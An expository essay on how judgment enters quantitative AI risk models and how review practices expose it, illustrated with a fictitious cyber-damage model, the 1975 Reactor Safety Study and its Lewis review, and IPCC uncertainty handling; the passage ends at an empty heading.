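# Review practices that expose judgment inside quantitative AI risk models

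## How judgment enters a quantitative risk model, and five ways to inspect it

A quantitative AI risk model uses stated inputs to calculate the probability or expected size of harm from AI systems. Its output might be the annual cost of AI-assisted cybercrime, or the probability that AI causes a catastrophe before some date. Forecasts of AI capabilities also count when a claim about risk depends on them. Engineers have built large quantitative risk models for nuclear plants since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The practice is still new for AI, and many of the inputs are judgments because the harms are rare or have not happened yet. Two teams can therefore do the same arithmetic correctly and publish very different figures. Five review practices help outsiders inspect these judgments: assumption registers, disclosed sensitivity analysis, independent re-estimation, pre-specification and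 structured challenge.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. In one, analysts build a scenario, a chain of causal steps from a hazard, such as an AI system that writes working malware, to a harm, such as stolen money. In the other, they estimate how likely the steps are and how large the harm would be. A benchmark score, which measures how many test tasks an AI system solves, is only an input to such a model because it leaves out who would use the capability and against whom.

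Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that verbal assessments often mix facts with preferences, and that they give no sound way to compare two risks or to account for one failure making another more likely. Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit, but they could not hold a manufacturer to "very rarely". The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite that rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and add two arguments that bear on review. First, a forecast that AI will multiply damages by ten can be shown to be wrong if damages stay flat, whereas a forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Second, explicit numbers help critics trace a disagreement to a specific input.

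### A small cyber model

Suppose analysts want to estimate the annual cost of ransomware attacks on small firms. They multiply the four inputs that the organisation SaferAI uses in its cyber models. All the numbers here are fictitious.

| Input | Without AI | Effect of AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | × 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | × 1.5 | 3 |
| Success rate per attempt | 5% | up to 8% | 8% |
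| Damage per success | $1 million | × 1.1 | $1.1 million |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | × 3.17 | about $317 million |

People in the field use "uplift" to mean the increase over the baseline that they attribute to AI help, whether in the number of attackers, their attempts, their success or the damage they cause.

A critic thinks AI will triple the number of attempts per attacker, since software can attack around the clock. That change alone raises the result to about $634 million. The two sides can now look for evidence about attempts per attacker instead of arguing over whether the threat is "serious". They can do this only because the analysts published their inputs. From the totals alone, nobody could tell which input was in dispute, because a success rate of 16%, or damage of $2.2 million per attack, would also produce $634 million.

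### Where judgment enters

Someone had to choose the example's scope before calculating anything. The example counts one type of attack, measures harm in dollars and assumes a human attacker, so it leaves out sabotage by states and AI agents that break into a company unasked. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts and their own later analysis. They suggest that many current methods may amount to lower-bound estimates, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the possible harm. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, though it can still help a defender decide what to fix.

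A model's structure is its steps, variables, links and curve shapes, as distinct from its numbers. In the example, each extra attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. If vulnerable firms run out, or defenders learn from the first wave, tripling the attempts will cost less than $634 million. The analysts would have to add a link between the number of attempts and the success rate to represent that. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models are snapshots with a fixed level of defence, and the field has no consensus on which kind of structure suits which AI risk.

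Parameters are the numbers in the model. The analysts might estimate the damage per attack from insurance claims, but no comparable record exists for AI's effect on attack attempts, so they would turn to expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. The organisers define the quantity, train the experts in expressing uncertainty, and ask each one for a range as well as a best guess. In a Delphi study, they also show the experts the group's answers and let them revise their own. The formal procedure guards against known biases, such as rating an event as likely because a recent case comes easily to mind.

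Paté-Cornell regards expert opinion as essential but controversial, and would use experts only for the parts of an analysis where they have real experience. This advice is hard to follow for AI risk. Workshop participants said that few people know both an attack domain and AI development well enough, and they discussed using generalist forecasters and language models instead. Jackson and colleagues consider the use of language models circular, because the estimator is then the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They also think the field relies on expert elicitation partly because tests of AI systems leave a gap that experts have to fill.

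Doubt about the attempts multiplier of 1.5 is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether the thousandth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first is structural uncertainty, which calls for a different remedy. Touzet and colleagues make a related distinction between estimation error, which more data can usually reduce, and approximation error, which remains as long as analysts keep the simplified form. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, the last of which covers what the analysts left out. Chance is a separate source of variation, and a minor one in this example. With 3,600 independent attempts at 8%, analysts should expect 288 successes a year, give or take about 16. Doubling the attempts multiplier to 3 adds another 288.

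#### Dependence between steps

The 8% success rate could come from multiplying two averages, a 40% chance that an attacker gets malware running and a 20% chance that the attacker evades detection. Multiplying them assumes that the two abilities are unrelated. If half the attackers are good at using AI, with rates of 70% and 35%, and the other half are bad at it, with rates of 10% and 5%, the averages are still 40% and 20%. But overall success rises to 12.5%, and annual damage rises from $317 million to about $495 million.

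Jackson and colleagues expect this pattern in practice, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. They report that most current models nevertheless assume independence, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Accounting for dependence takes much more work as a model grows, because five parameters form ten pairs that might move together, and ten parameters form forty-five. Touzet and colleagues describe tools for doing this, including Bayesian networks (diagrams of which events affect the probability of which others). But those tools require further judgments, which is one reason to keep a model small.

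#### Pooling the experts

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Ask two experts for the success rate of an AI-assisted attack, and let one answer 1% and the other 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 10.5%. A rival rule, which many forecasters prefer, works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are 1/99 for 1% and 1/4 for 20%. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

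√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050, which is a probability of about 4.8%.

Replacing 8% with 10.5% in the cyber model yields about $416 million a year, and replacing it with 4.8% yields about $190 million. The geometric result, 4.8%, is below the 5% baseline, so AI would appear to make attackers slightly less effective.

Both rules are defensible. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extremely low answers. If the low expert moves from 1% to 0.01%, it drops to about 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. This sensitivity is useful if the low expert has good reasons for the estimate. Another advantage is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when events are rare and important, because one unreliable source can move an average of log odds arbitrarily far, and because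 the chance that the higher expert has good reasons should weigh heavily when the stakes are large. For expected damage in a model like this one, the arithmetic mean also gives the same answer as calculating each expert's total separately ($40 million and $792 million) and averaging the two. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, also covers imprecise probabilities, which would let the analysts carry the disagreement forward as a range.

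#### Simulation and the headline figure

A single number for each input does not show how unsure the analysts are about it. Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, multiplies the values, stores the product, and repeats this many thousands of times. The stored products form a distribution of annual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which reports SaferAI's cyber models, applies this sampling to each expert's answers separately.

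In this simulation, the four values in the example's last column are medians, and each input has a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% range from a little under half its median to a little over twice it. If the inputs vary independently, the median result is still $317 million. The mean is about $522 million, because a few very bad draws pull it up, and the 90% range for the total is about $61 million to $1.6 billion. If the inputs rise and fall in perfect step, the median stays the same, but the mean rises to roughly $2.3 billion. The simulation only works out the consequences of the ranges and the links between inputs that somebody chose.

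Choosing which figure goes in the summary is also a judgment. A company that wants to reassure readers could report the median, while a campaigner could report the $1.6 billion, and both would be describing the same run accurately. Paté-Cornell warns that an expected value alone is not enough for decision-makers who care most about extreme losses. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale from her earlier work that ranks a single best estimate below a full curve of possible losses, and one curve below a family of curves whose spread shows how far the experts differ. In the example, that would mean plotting separate curves for the expert at 1% and the expert at 20%.

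### Five practices for inspecting the choices

An assumption register lists what must be true for an estimate to hold, along with the evidence for each item, its owner and the sign that would show it false. An entry for the cyber model might record the assumption that attackers with AI make three attempts a year, with six interviews as evidence, the threat analyst as owner, and incident logs averaging four or more as the sign that it is false. A reader who doubts the 1.5 can then see how thin its support is and whom to ask. But the entry doesn't show how much the total depends on the assumption. And if nobody on the team noticed that the model assumes an endless supply of victims, the register will omit that assumption.

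Sensitivity analysis measures how much a judgment matters by changing the model's inputs or structure and reporting how far the result moves. When a model only multiplies its inputs together, the same percentage change in any input has the same effect, so what matters is how wrong each could plausibly be. Raising the damage multiplier from 1.1 to 1.3 lifts the total to about $374 million, while raising the attempts multiplier from 1.5 to 3 lifts it to $634 million, so attempts deserve the next month of research. Disclosing every variation matters because a team could run twenty and publish only the five with the least alarming results. Even with full disclosure, the modelers chose the ranges, and readers cannot vary a factor the model omits. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, though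 they concede that a model can pass this check and still misrepresent the world.

Both practices leave the original authors in charge, whereas in independent re-estimation other people produce their own numbers for the same question, with the same model or a new one. Newcomers who use the four-factor model may put attempts at three times the baseline, and the gap of $317 million then becomes public. Those who build their own model may include the limited supply of victims. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence. That is reasonable, but totals can agree by accident. A team that triples attempts and puts success at 4% also arrives at $317 million, while disagreeing with the original team on two of the four inputs. People who read the same incident reports may also make the same errors.

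In pre-specification, the team fixes the model's structure, definitions and combination rules before anyone supplies or sees the estimates. Otherwise, analysts who have already heard 1% and 20% can choose between results of $190 million and $416 million by choosing a pooling rule, perhaps without admitting that they are doing so. A written plan also lets a reader compare it with the finished model and ask about every departure. Pre-specification doesn't ensure that the plan is good. A team can commit early to a model that leaves out defenders, and Jackson and colleagues note that structural choices are hard to revisit once made.

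The two experts may also have been answering different questions. Perhaps the one at 1% had in mind every automated probe of a firm's network, and the one at 20% only careful attacks on a chosen victim. The average of their answers would then apply to neither kind of attack. The practice most likely to catch this is structured challenge, in which people who disagree must answer one another and record what would change their minds. Paté-Cornell recommends something similar, seating experts around a table to discuss their sources and mental models. Structured challenge does not test beliefs that everyone at the table shares. People may also defer to a confident colleague, but a written record of the reasons helps outsiders notice this.

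### How far the field documents its choices

Published practice in AI falls well short of these descriptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on managing risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. It finds limited research that deals explicitly with measures or estimates of risk, and some work that mentions measures with little or no explanation of how they were derived. Regulation has not fixed this. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, an estimate can be anything from a label such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution, and Ziosi and colleagues see no specific guidance on how to present one without hiding its uncertainty or the variety of paths to harm. Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

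Jackson and colleagues treat assumption tracking as something the field still has to build. They propose a system that would attach evidence and a confidence level to the assumptions behind each parameter, so that a new attack campaign or a more capable AI system would prompt a revision. They also want evaluators to be independent of developers, and would bar an organisation from auditing a model it had helped a developer with.

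These surveys are limited evidence. Both set out research agendas, and neither counts how many published models justify their independence assumptions or disclose their inputs. They are also not independent of each other, since they share four authors and several contributors work at SaferAI, whose models both papers discuss. They do offer the informed view of people who build such models and find the documentation inadequate, a criticism that at least does not serve their own interests.

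The workshop's participants wanted developers to disclose more about their models, but worried that a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. They favoured tiers of access, with sensitive details going only to trusted technical bodies. Some thought that structural information would often be more useful to share than raw parameter values. For the cyber model, sharing only the structure would be an awkward compromise, because an outsider who received the four factors without the 1.5 could point out that defenders are missing but could not discover that the dispute was about attempts.

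## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the review that faulted its error bounds

In 1957 an official US study estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but experts did not think anyone could calculate how likely one was. Fifteen years later the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's proposal to estimate how often each component fails, then use computers to combine those probabilities along the many chains of failure that could end in an accident. The Commission wanted the answer partly to advise Congress on extending the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents.

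The work took three years and about $4 million. The NRC, which had taken over the older agency's regulatory duties, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often cited by its report number, WASH-1400. Its best-known result was a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the fuel would overheat and melt. No commercial reactor in the United States had had a melted core, so nobody could check this estimate against past cases. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the stated uncertainty much too small.

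### From a burst pipe to a core melt

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An "and" gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure, and an "or" gate joins faults that can each cause it alone.

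Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core. Each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. Both run on the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. (These numbers are fictitious.)

Both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Cooling fails: 0.0001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the event tree multiplies 0.001 by 0.0011, which gives one core melt in about 900,000 years. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply could do the arithmetic correctly and would still get one in 10 million years.

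The method is useful because engineers can count failures of pumps and power supplies, whereas core melts are too rare to count. But a real reactor has billions of possible paths through its trees, so the team had to pick a small number that seemed to matter. It analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 plants it expected to be operating by about 1980. It estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of radioactive release size, weather and exposed population. For all 100 plants together, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, which it compared to the chance of a meteor doing the same.

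### Where judgment supplied the numbers

Reactors had not run long enough to supply all the failure rates the study needed, so the team borrowed data from non-nuclear equipment, sometimes fitted a distribution to a few observations, and asked experts where it had no usable data, including for some human errors. Lewis and colleagues thought this was necessary and mostly reasonable. They pointed out that people had guessed only the probabilities of individual steps, often ones they had experience with, and not the overall probability of a core melt. They were more worried about events nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

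The team had more trouble with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up. The shared power supply in the example is easy to draw on a fault tree, but it is much harder to list everything a fire or an earthquake might break at once.

For some common-cause failures, the team calculated a low and a high estimate and took a value between them. One case was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If 1 in every 100 single failures involves all of them, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean:

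√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The arithmetic mean of the same two estimates is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Choosing which mean to use is the same kind of choice as the pooling rule in the cyber model, but it matters much more here. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They called the low estimate absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay symmetrically between the two estimates.

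The reviewers preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which was based on an actual failure. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found that the entire rapid-shutdown system did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system was needed, four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. The study's figure for the whole system was therefore less inaccurate than the control-rod calculation might suggest, but a reader in 1975 had no good way to know that.

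The team's treatment of a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows how the choice of a probability curve can mislead. The fire disabled several safety systems, and after five and a half hours the last four pressure-relief valves failed too, because their shared air tank ran out. The team modelled the timing as random, with a curve that implied a 63% chance of the valves failing earlier, when the reactor was producing more heat. By the same reasoning, Lewis and colleagues noted, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

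### What the Lewis panel was asked to do, and what it found

The review began with letters from Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs and had misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. Their job was to clarify what the study had achieved, assess peer comments and the replies to them, examine the state of the method, and advise whether and how regulators should use it.

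Lewis described the result as "truly an independent study", though the panel had some ties to the interested parties. Robert Budnitz became deputy director of the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the report came out, and Walter Loewenstein worked at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. Despite these ties, the report was not obviously lenient.

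The panel praised the study, calling its combination of fault trees and event trees the best available tool for the job, provided that analysts had adequate data. The study had already led engineers to fix a check valve problem in the affected plants that was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one of the two reactor types. It had also found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk, and the panel complained that the NRC had not changed its research and inspection priorities enough in response.

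The panel was much harsher about the error bounds. WASH-1400 gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction, which puts the core-melt figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The panel was "certain that the error bands are understated" but would not say by how much. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and uncertainties that dropped out partway through the calculation. The averaging rule for the control rods, for example, had reduced a range spanning a factor of a million to a single number. Applying results from two reactors to 100 added more uncertainty that the team had not counted. In one of the two reactors studied, an automatic pump shut-off cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10, but many other reactors lacked one.

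The panel could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The study gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry, which would make the estimate too high. Missing accident sequences and badly handled common-cause failures would make it too low. Members also disagreed about how much the missing sequences mattered. Some thought they would raise the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was still loose, because a few hundred reactor-years without a melt are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year from 1 in 2,000.

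The panel produced no core-melt estimate of its own, had no expert on human error, and did not check the team's claim that the many sequences the team had discarded were unimportant when added together. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that WASH-1400's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small, and that the results could be too low by at most a factor of 4. The two reviews agreed that the error bars were too narrow, but only the contractor claimed to know the direction of the error. EPRI's members owned reactors, so the finding that the risk was lower than WASH-1400 had estimated needs more scrutiny than the finding that the uncertainty was larger.

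### An unreadable report with a reassuring summary

WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick and had no index or continuous page numbering. About thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, and another appendix referred readers to both copies with no note that they were identical. The panel called the study "inscrutable" and found it very hard to follow any calculation from start to finish.

Outsiders could review only the parts of the study they could follow, and they found errors there. In reply to comments about contaminated groundwater, the team had written that radioactive strontium in a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted level. The panel redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and found that the strontium would exceed the limit by a factor of 10. The panel also found that staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft, though it conceded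 that many of the comments were worthless.

Most people read only the executive summary, which the panel thought was written for the public "in a generally soothing tone" and described the full report poorly. One table listed a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, next to 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, and gave no uncertainty for either. The charts comparing reactors with hurricanes and plane crashes counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancers. Reviewers had repeatedly asked for the label "early fatalities", but the staff had not added it. The summary explained the restriction in a footnote, discussed cancers elsewhere and printed the factor of 5 beneath the charts, but the comparison with everyday dangers was much easier to remember. An NRC history says that some officials had wanted to use fault trees to make such comparisons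 and prove that reactors were safe.

### What the Commission did in January 1979

When the study came out, the NRC praised it in a press release as "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary", agreed that peer review had been inadequate, and said that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident.

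It did not abandon the method. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of analysis, in regulatory decisions. Instructions to the staff set out what they could and could not do with the numbers:

- They could use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, if they took the panel's criticisms into account.
- They could not make those estimates the main basis for any regulatory decision.
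- They could not compare reactors' overall risk with other dangers without showing how wide the uncertainty was.
- They could not use the model of health effects to license individual sites until someone had refined it and run sensitivity tests.

The staff also had to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received WASH-1400, attach it to all future copies, and look for past licensing decisions that had relied on the study. This correction was unusually thorough, since most readers of a withdrawn number never learn of the withdrawal.

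### Giving several teams the same system

The Lewis panel criticised one team's model but did not build a competing one. In the 1980s, European reliability analysts, including Amendola and Poucet, ran benchmark exercises in which several teams analysed the same system. Many-analyst studies in social science later took a similar approach, giving several teams the same data.

An exercise like this can separate disagreement about a model's structure from disagreement about its data. In the example of the two emergency pumps, Team A includes the shared power supply and gets a failure probability of 0.0011. Team B forgets the supply but thinks each pump fails 1 time in 50, and gets 0.0004. These answers differ by a factor of less than 3. If both teams use A's data but keep their own fault trees, A still gets 0.0011 but B gets 0.0001, a factor of 11 apart. If they share A's tree and keep their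 own data, they get 0.0011 and 0.0014. Most of the disagreement was about structure, but the original answers hid this because B's higher estimate of pump failure partly made up for the missing power supply.

### Did review make the numbers any better?

Later US practice made both the judgments and the review more formal. NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study, used documented expert elicitation, so readers could see what the experts answered and why. In June 1989 the NRC appointed a committee of American and international specialists to check the study's methods and conclusions, because it planned to rely on them in its severe accident policy. Standards for probabilistic risk assessment later made peer review a routine requirement.

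A sceptic can reply that all this only improved the paperwork, because reviewers can check whether a calculation follows accepted practice but cannot observe enough core melts to check its result. Lewis accepted this point about his own review. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he agreed that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

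Defenders of the method answer that regulators can make good use of it without trusting the total. The faulty check valve was worth fixing whether the chance of a melt was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000. The ranking of dangers also held up well in an early test. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began as a transient, became a small leak when a relief valve stuck open, and got worse when operators cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified all three as important. The accident fit the study's overall estimate less well. At 1 in 20,000 per year, the chance of a melt in the first 400 reactor-years was only about 2%, but one accident is very weak evidence about a rate.

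I think the defenders are right about the check valve but too confident about rankings in general. A ranking is also wrong if the model omits something important or gets the common causes of failure wrong. WASH-1400 treated earthquakes as a negligible part of the risk, partly because it used the square-root method to estimate the chance of two safety systems failing together. The panel pointed out that an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, and that other researchers, using different assumptions, had found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

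## How the IPCC documents and reviews its uncertainty judgments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does most of its reviewing before publication, whereas the Lewis panel examined the Reactor Safety Study three years after it came out. Anyone can later read what the IPCC's reviewers wrote and how the authors replied. Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to inform governments about climate change. More than a thousand volunteer scientists serve in three working groups, which cover the physical climate (I), the impacts of climate change (II) and ways to limit it (III). They assess published research rather than carry out new studies, so when they state how sure they are of a finding, they are usually judging other people's work.

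Much of the evidence on how well this system works comes from *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The United Nations and the IPCC asked for the review after critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment.

### Confidence, likelihood and the traceable account

Climate scientists sometimes have enough data to calculate a probability, and sometimes have only a few studies that agree. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors a separate vocabulary for each situation.

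Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", without using a formula. More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but two author teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

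Likelihood describes how probable an outcome is:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood categories overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors may use "about as likely as not" for a fair coin landing heads, but not to mean that they don't know. If nobody has studied a question, they rate the evidence and give no probability.

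Authors report uncertainty in as much detail as their knowledge allows. If they know only that a quantity will rise, they give a level of confidence and explain why they do not expect it to fall. If they can defend a range, they attach a likelihood to it when possible and discuss outcomes outside it. If they have a full probability distribution, they should publish its percentiles and describe its tails, because an improbable outcome may matter most to someone managing a risk.

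IPCC authors are supposed to write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so that readers don't have the trouble following it that the Lewis panel had with the Reactor Safety Study. The account may also cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled different kinds of evidence, and what they assumed. It records some of what an assumption register would, but in prose, and without naming an owner for each assumption or a sign that would show it to be false.

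Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors stay too close to the numbers in earlier reports. They suggest that team members write down their own assessments before any discussion, much as experts do in the first round of a Delphi study. Authors do not have to follow this suggestion or publish what they wrote down, so a reader of the finished chapter cannot tell whether "high confidence" began as a unanimous view or as a compromise.

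### Tracing one finding back to its evidence

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming scientists expect once the climate has fully adjusted to a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, gives the current best estimate as 3°C. That figure comes from Working Group I's 2021 summary for policymakers. Paragraph A.4.4 of the summary also gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C and medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C.

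A very likely range leaves about a 5% chance on each side, so the authors put the chance of more than 5°C of warming at roughly 1 in 20. The "medium" confidence rating means they consider the 5°C limit less secure than the lower one. Under the 2010 guidance, authors can give a probability without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high.

IPCC authors put chapter and section numbers in curly brackets after the findings in their summaries, so that readers can look up the support for each. For climate sensitivity, the brackets cite section 7.5.5 of the full report. In a list of corrections, the IPCC printed wording that cites this section beside the wording in the summary. The two versions agree on every temperature they both give. The version that cites the section adds that sensitivity is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C. But it leaves out the confidence levels, so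 a reader who saw only that version would think the two ends of the very likely range were equally secure.

The chapter's authors relied on four lines of evidence:

- the physics of processes such as cloud formation
- the warming that instruments have recorded since the nineteenth century
- past climates, including ice ages
- "emergent constraints", which use relationships found across many climate models to infer sensitivity from something scientists can observe

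The instrumental record and past climates set one-sided limits. The IPCC notes beside its chart of these estimates that an "extremely likely" limit (more than 95% probability) corresponds to one side of a "very likely" range. Both leave a 5% chance that the value lies beyond that point. Without this note, a reader might think the limit is the stronger claim.

The authors then had to decide how much the four lines of evidence together could narrow the range. Suppose, in a made-up example, that each line gives an estimate of 3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, so that its 90% range is 1.4°C to 4.6°C. If the errors in the four lines are unrelated, averaging the estimates narrows the range to 2.2°C to 3.8°C. If the errors in every pair of lines have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the lines depend on similar models, averaging narrows the range only to 1.7°C to 4.3°C.

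The chapter states that all four lines of evidence are improbable to share a bias, and that the combined range does not need to be widened for unknown errors. It acknowledges that every line relies on climate models to some extent, although it does not count the models' own sensitivity values as a line of evidence. The previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate. The new likely range spans 1.5°C, half as much. A critic who suspects that the models share an error can find the judgment and challenge it, but cannot rerun a calculation to see how much a different view of independence would change the combined range, because that range was reached by expert judgment.

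### From first draft to line-by-line approval

Review starts informally with early text. When a working group has a complete first draft, experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leadership comment on it. The lead authors revise the draft, and the same experts review the second version together with government representatives, who also comment on the draft summary for policymakers. In recent assessments, some governments have let other interested people comment too.

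Each chapter has at least two review editors who do not write it. They check that its authors have dealt properly with the review comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The lead authors have the final say on content.

According to the InterAcademy Council, the 2007 Working Group II report drew 22,205 expert comments on its first draft, then 10,826 expert and 4,047 government comments on its second, for a total of 37,078. It was one of three reports, which together drew about 90,000 comments.

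The authors must record a response to each comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. In the following assessment, the record for one chapter's first draft is 72 pages long. One reviewer suggested papers on Arctic sea ice and atmospheric circulation. The authors rejected them because the subject was outside the chapter's scope and belonged elsewhere in the assessment. Even if the reviewer disagreed, outsiders can see why the authors rejected the papers.

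Finally, government representatives negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. These sessions last several days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. The InterAcademy Council also worried that authors may have to contradict their own government's representatives while sitting beside them.

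The scientists' veto is better at keeping a summary accurate than at keeping its emphasis balanced. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts concentrated more on negative effects than the full report did, and that governments had agreed to this approach. Even if every sentence in a summary matches the chapters, the choice of which findings to include can give readers a skewed picture.

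### The Himalayan glacier date

The chapter on Asia in the 2007 report contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The source was a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which no journal had peer-reviewed.

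The InterAcademy Council used the published comments to reconstruct what had happened. Six experts reviewed this part of the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences, writing "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team noted "Missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text.

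Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, which measurements suggested were growing. She supplied references, which the authors said they could not obtain but would consider for the final version. A member of the IPCC's technical staff pointed out that the whole section had only one reference, and the authors replied that they had added more.

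The Indian government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary for policymakers and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors removed the relevant boxes and reworded the statements, but the claim remained in the chapter and in the longer technical summary. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who had contributed to the same assessment, later said he had also warned colleagues in late 2006, months before publication.

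The reviewers noticed the problem, though none proposed a better date. The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the reviewers' comments carefully, and the review editors for not insisting that they do so. The published record made it possible to trace this failure, but only after the error had become a scandal.

In its official reply, the IPCC (2010) called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that its authors had applied well-established procedures badly. It noted that the claim took up one paragraph of a 938-page report, and defended the report's broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up and reduce water supplies. The reply gave no corrected date.

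### What the InterAcademy Council found

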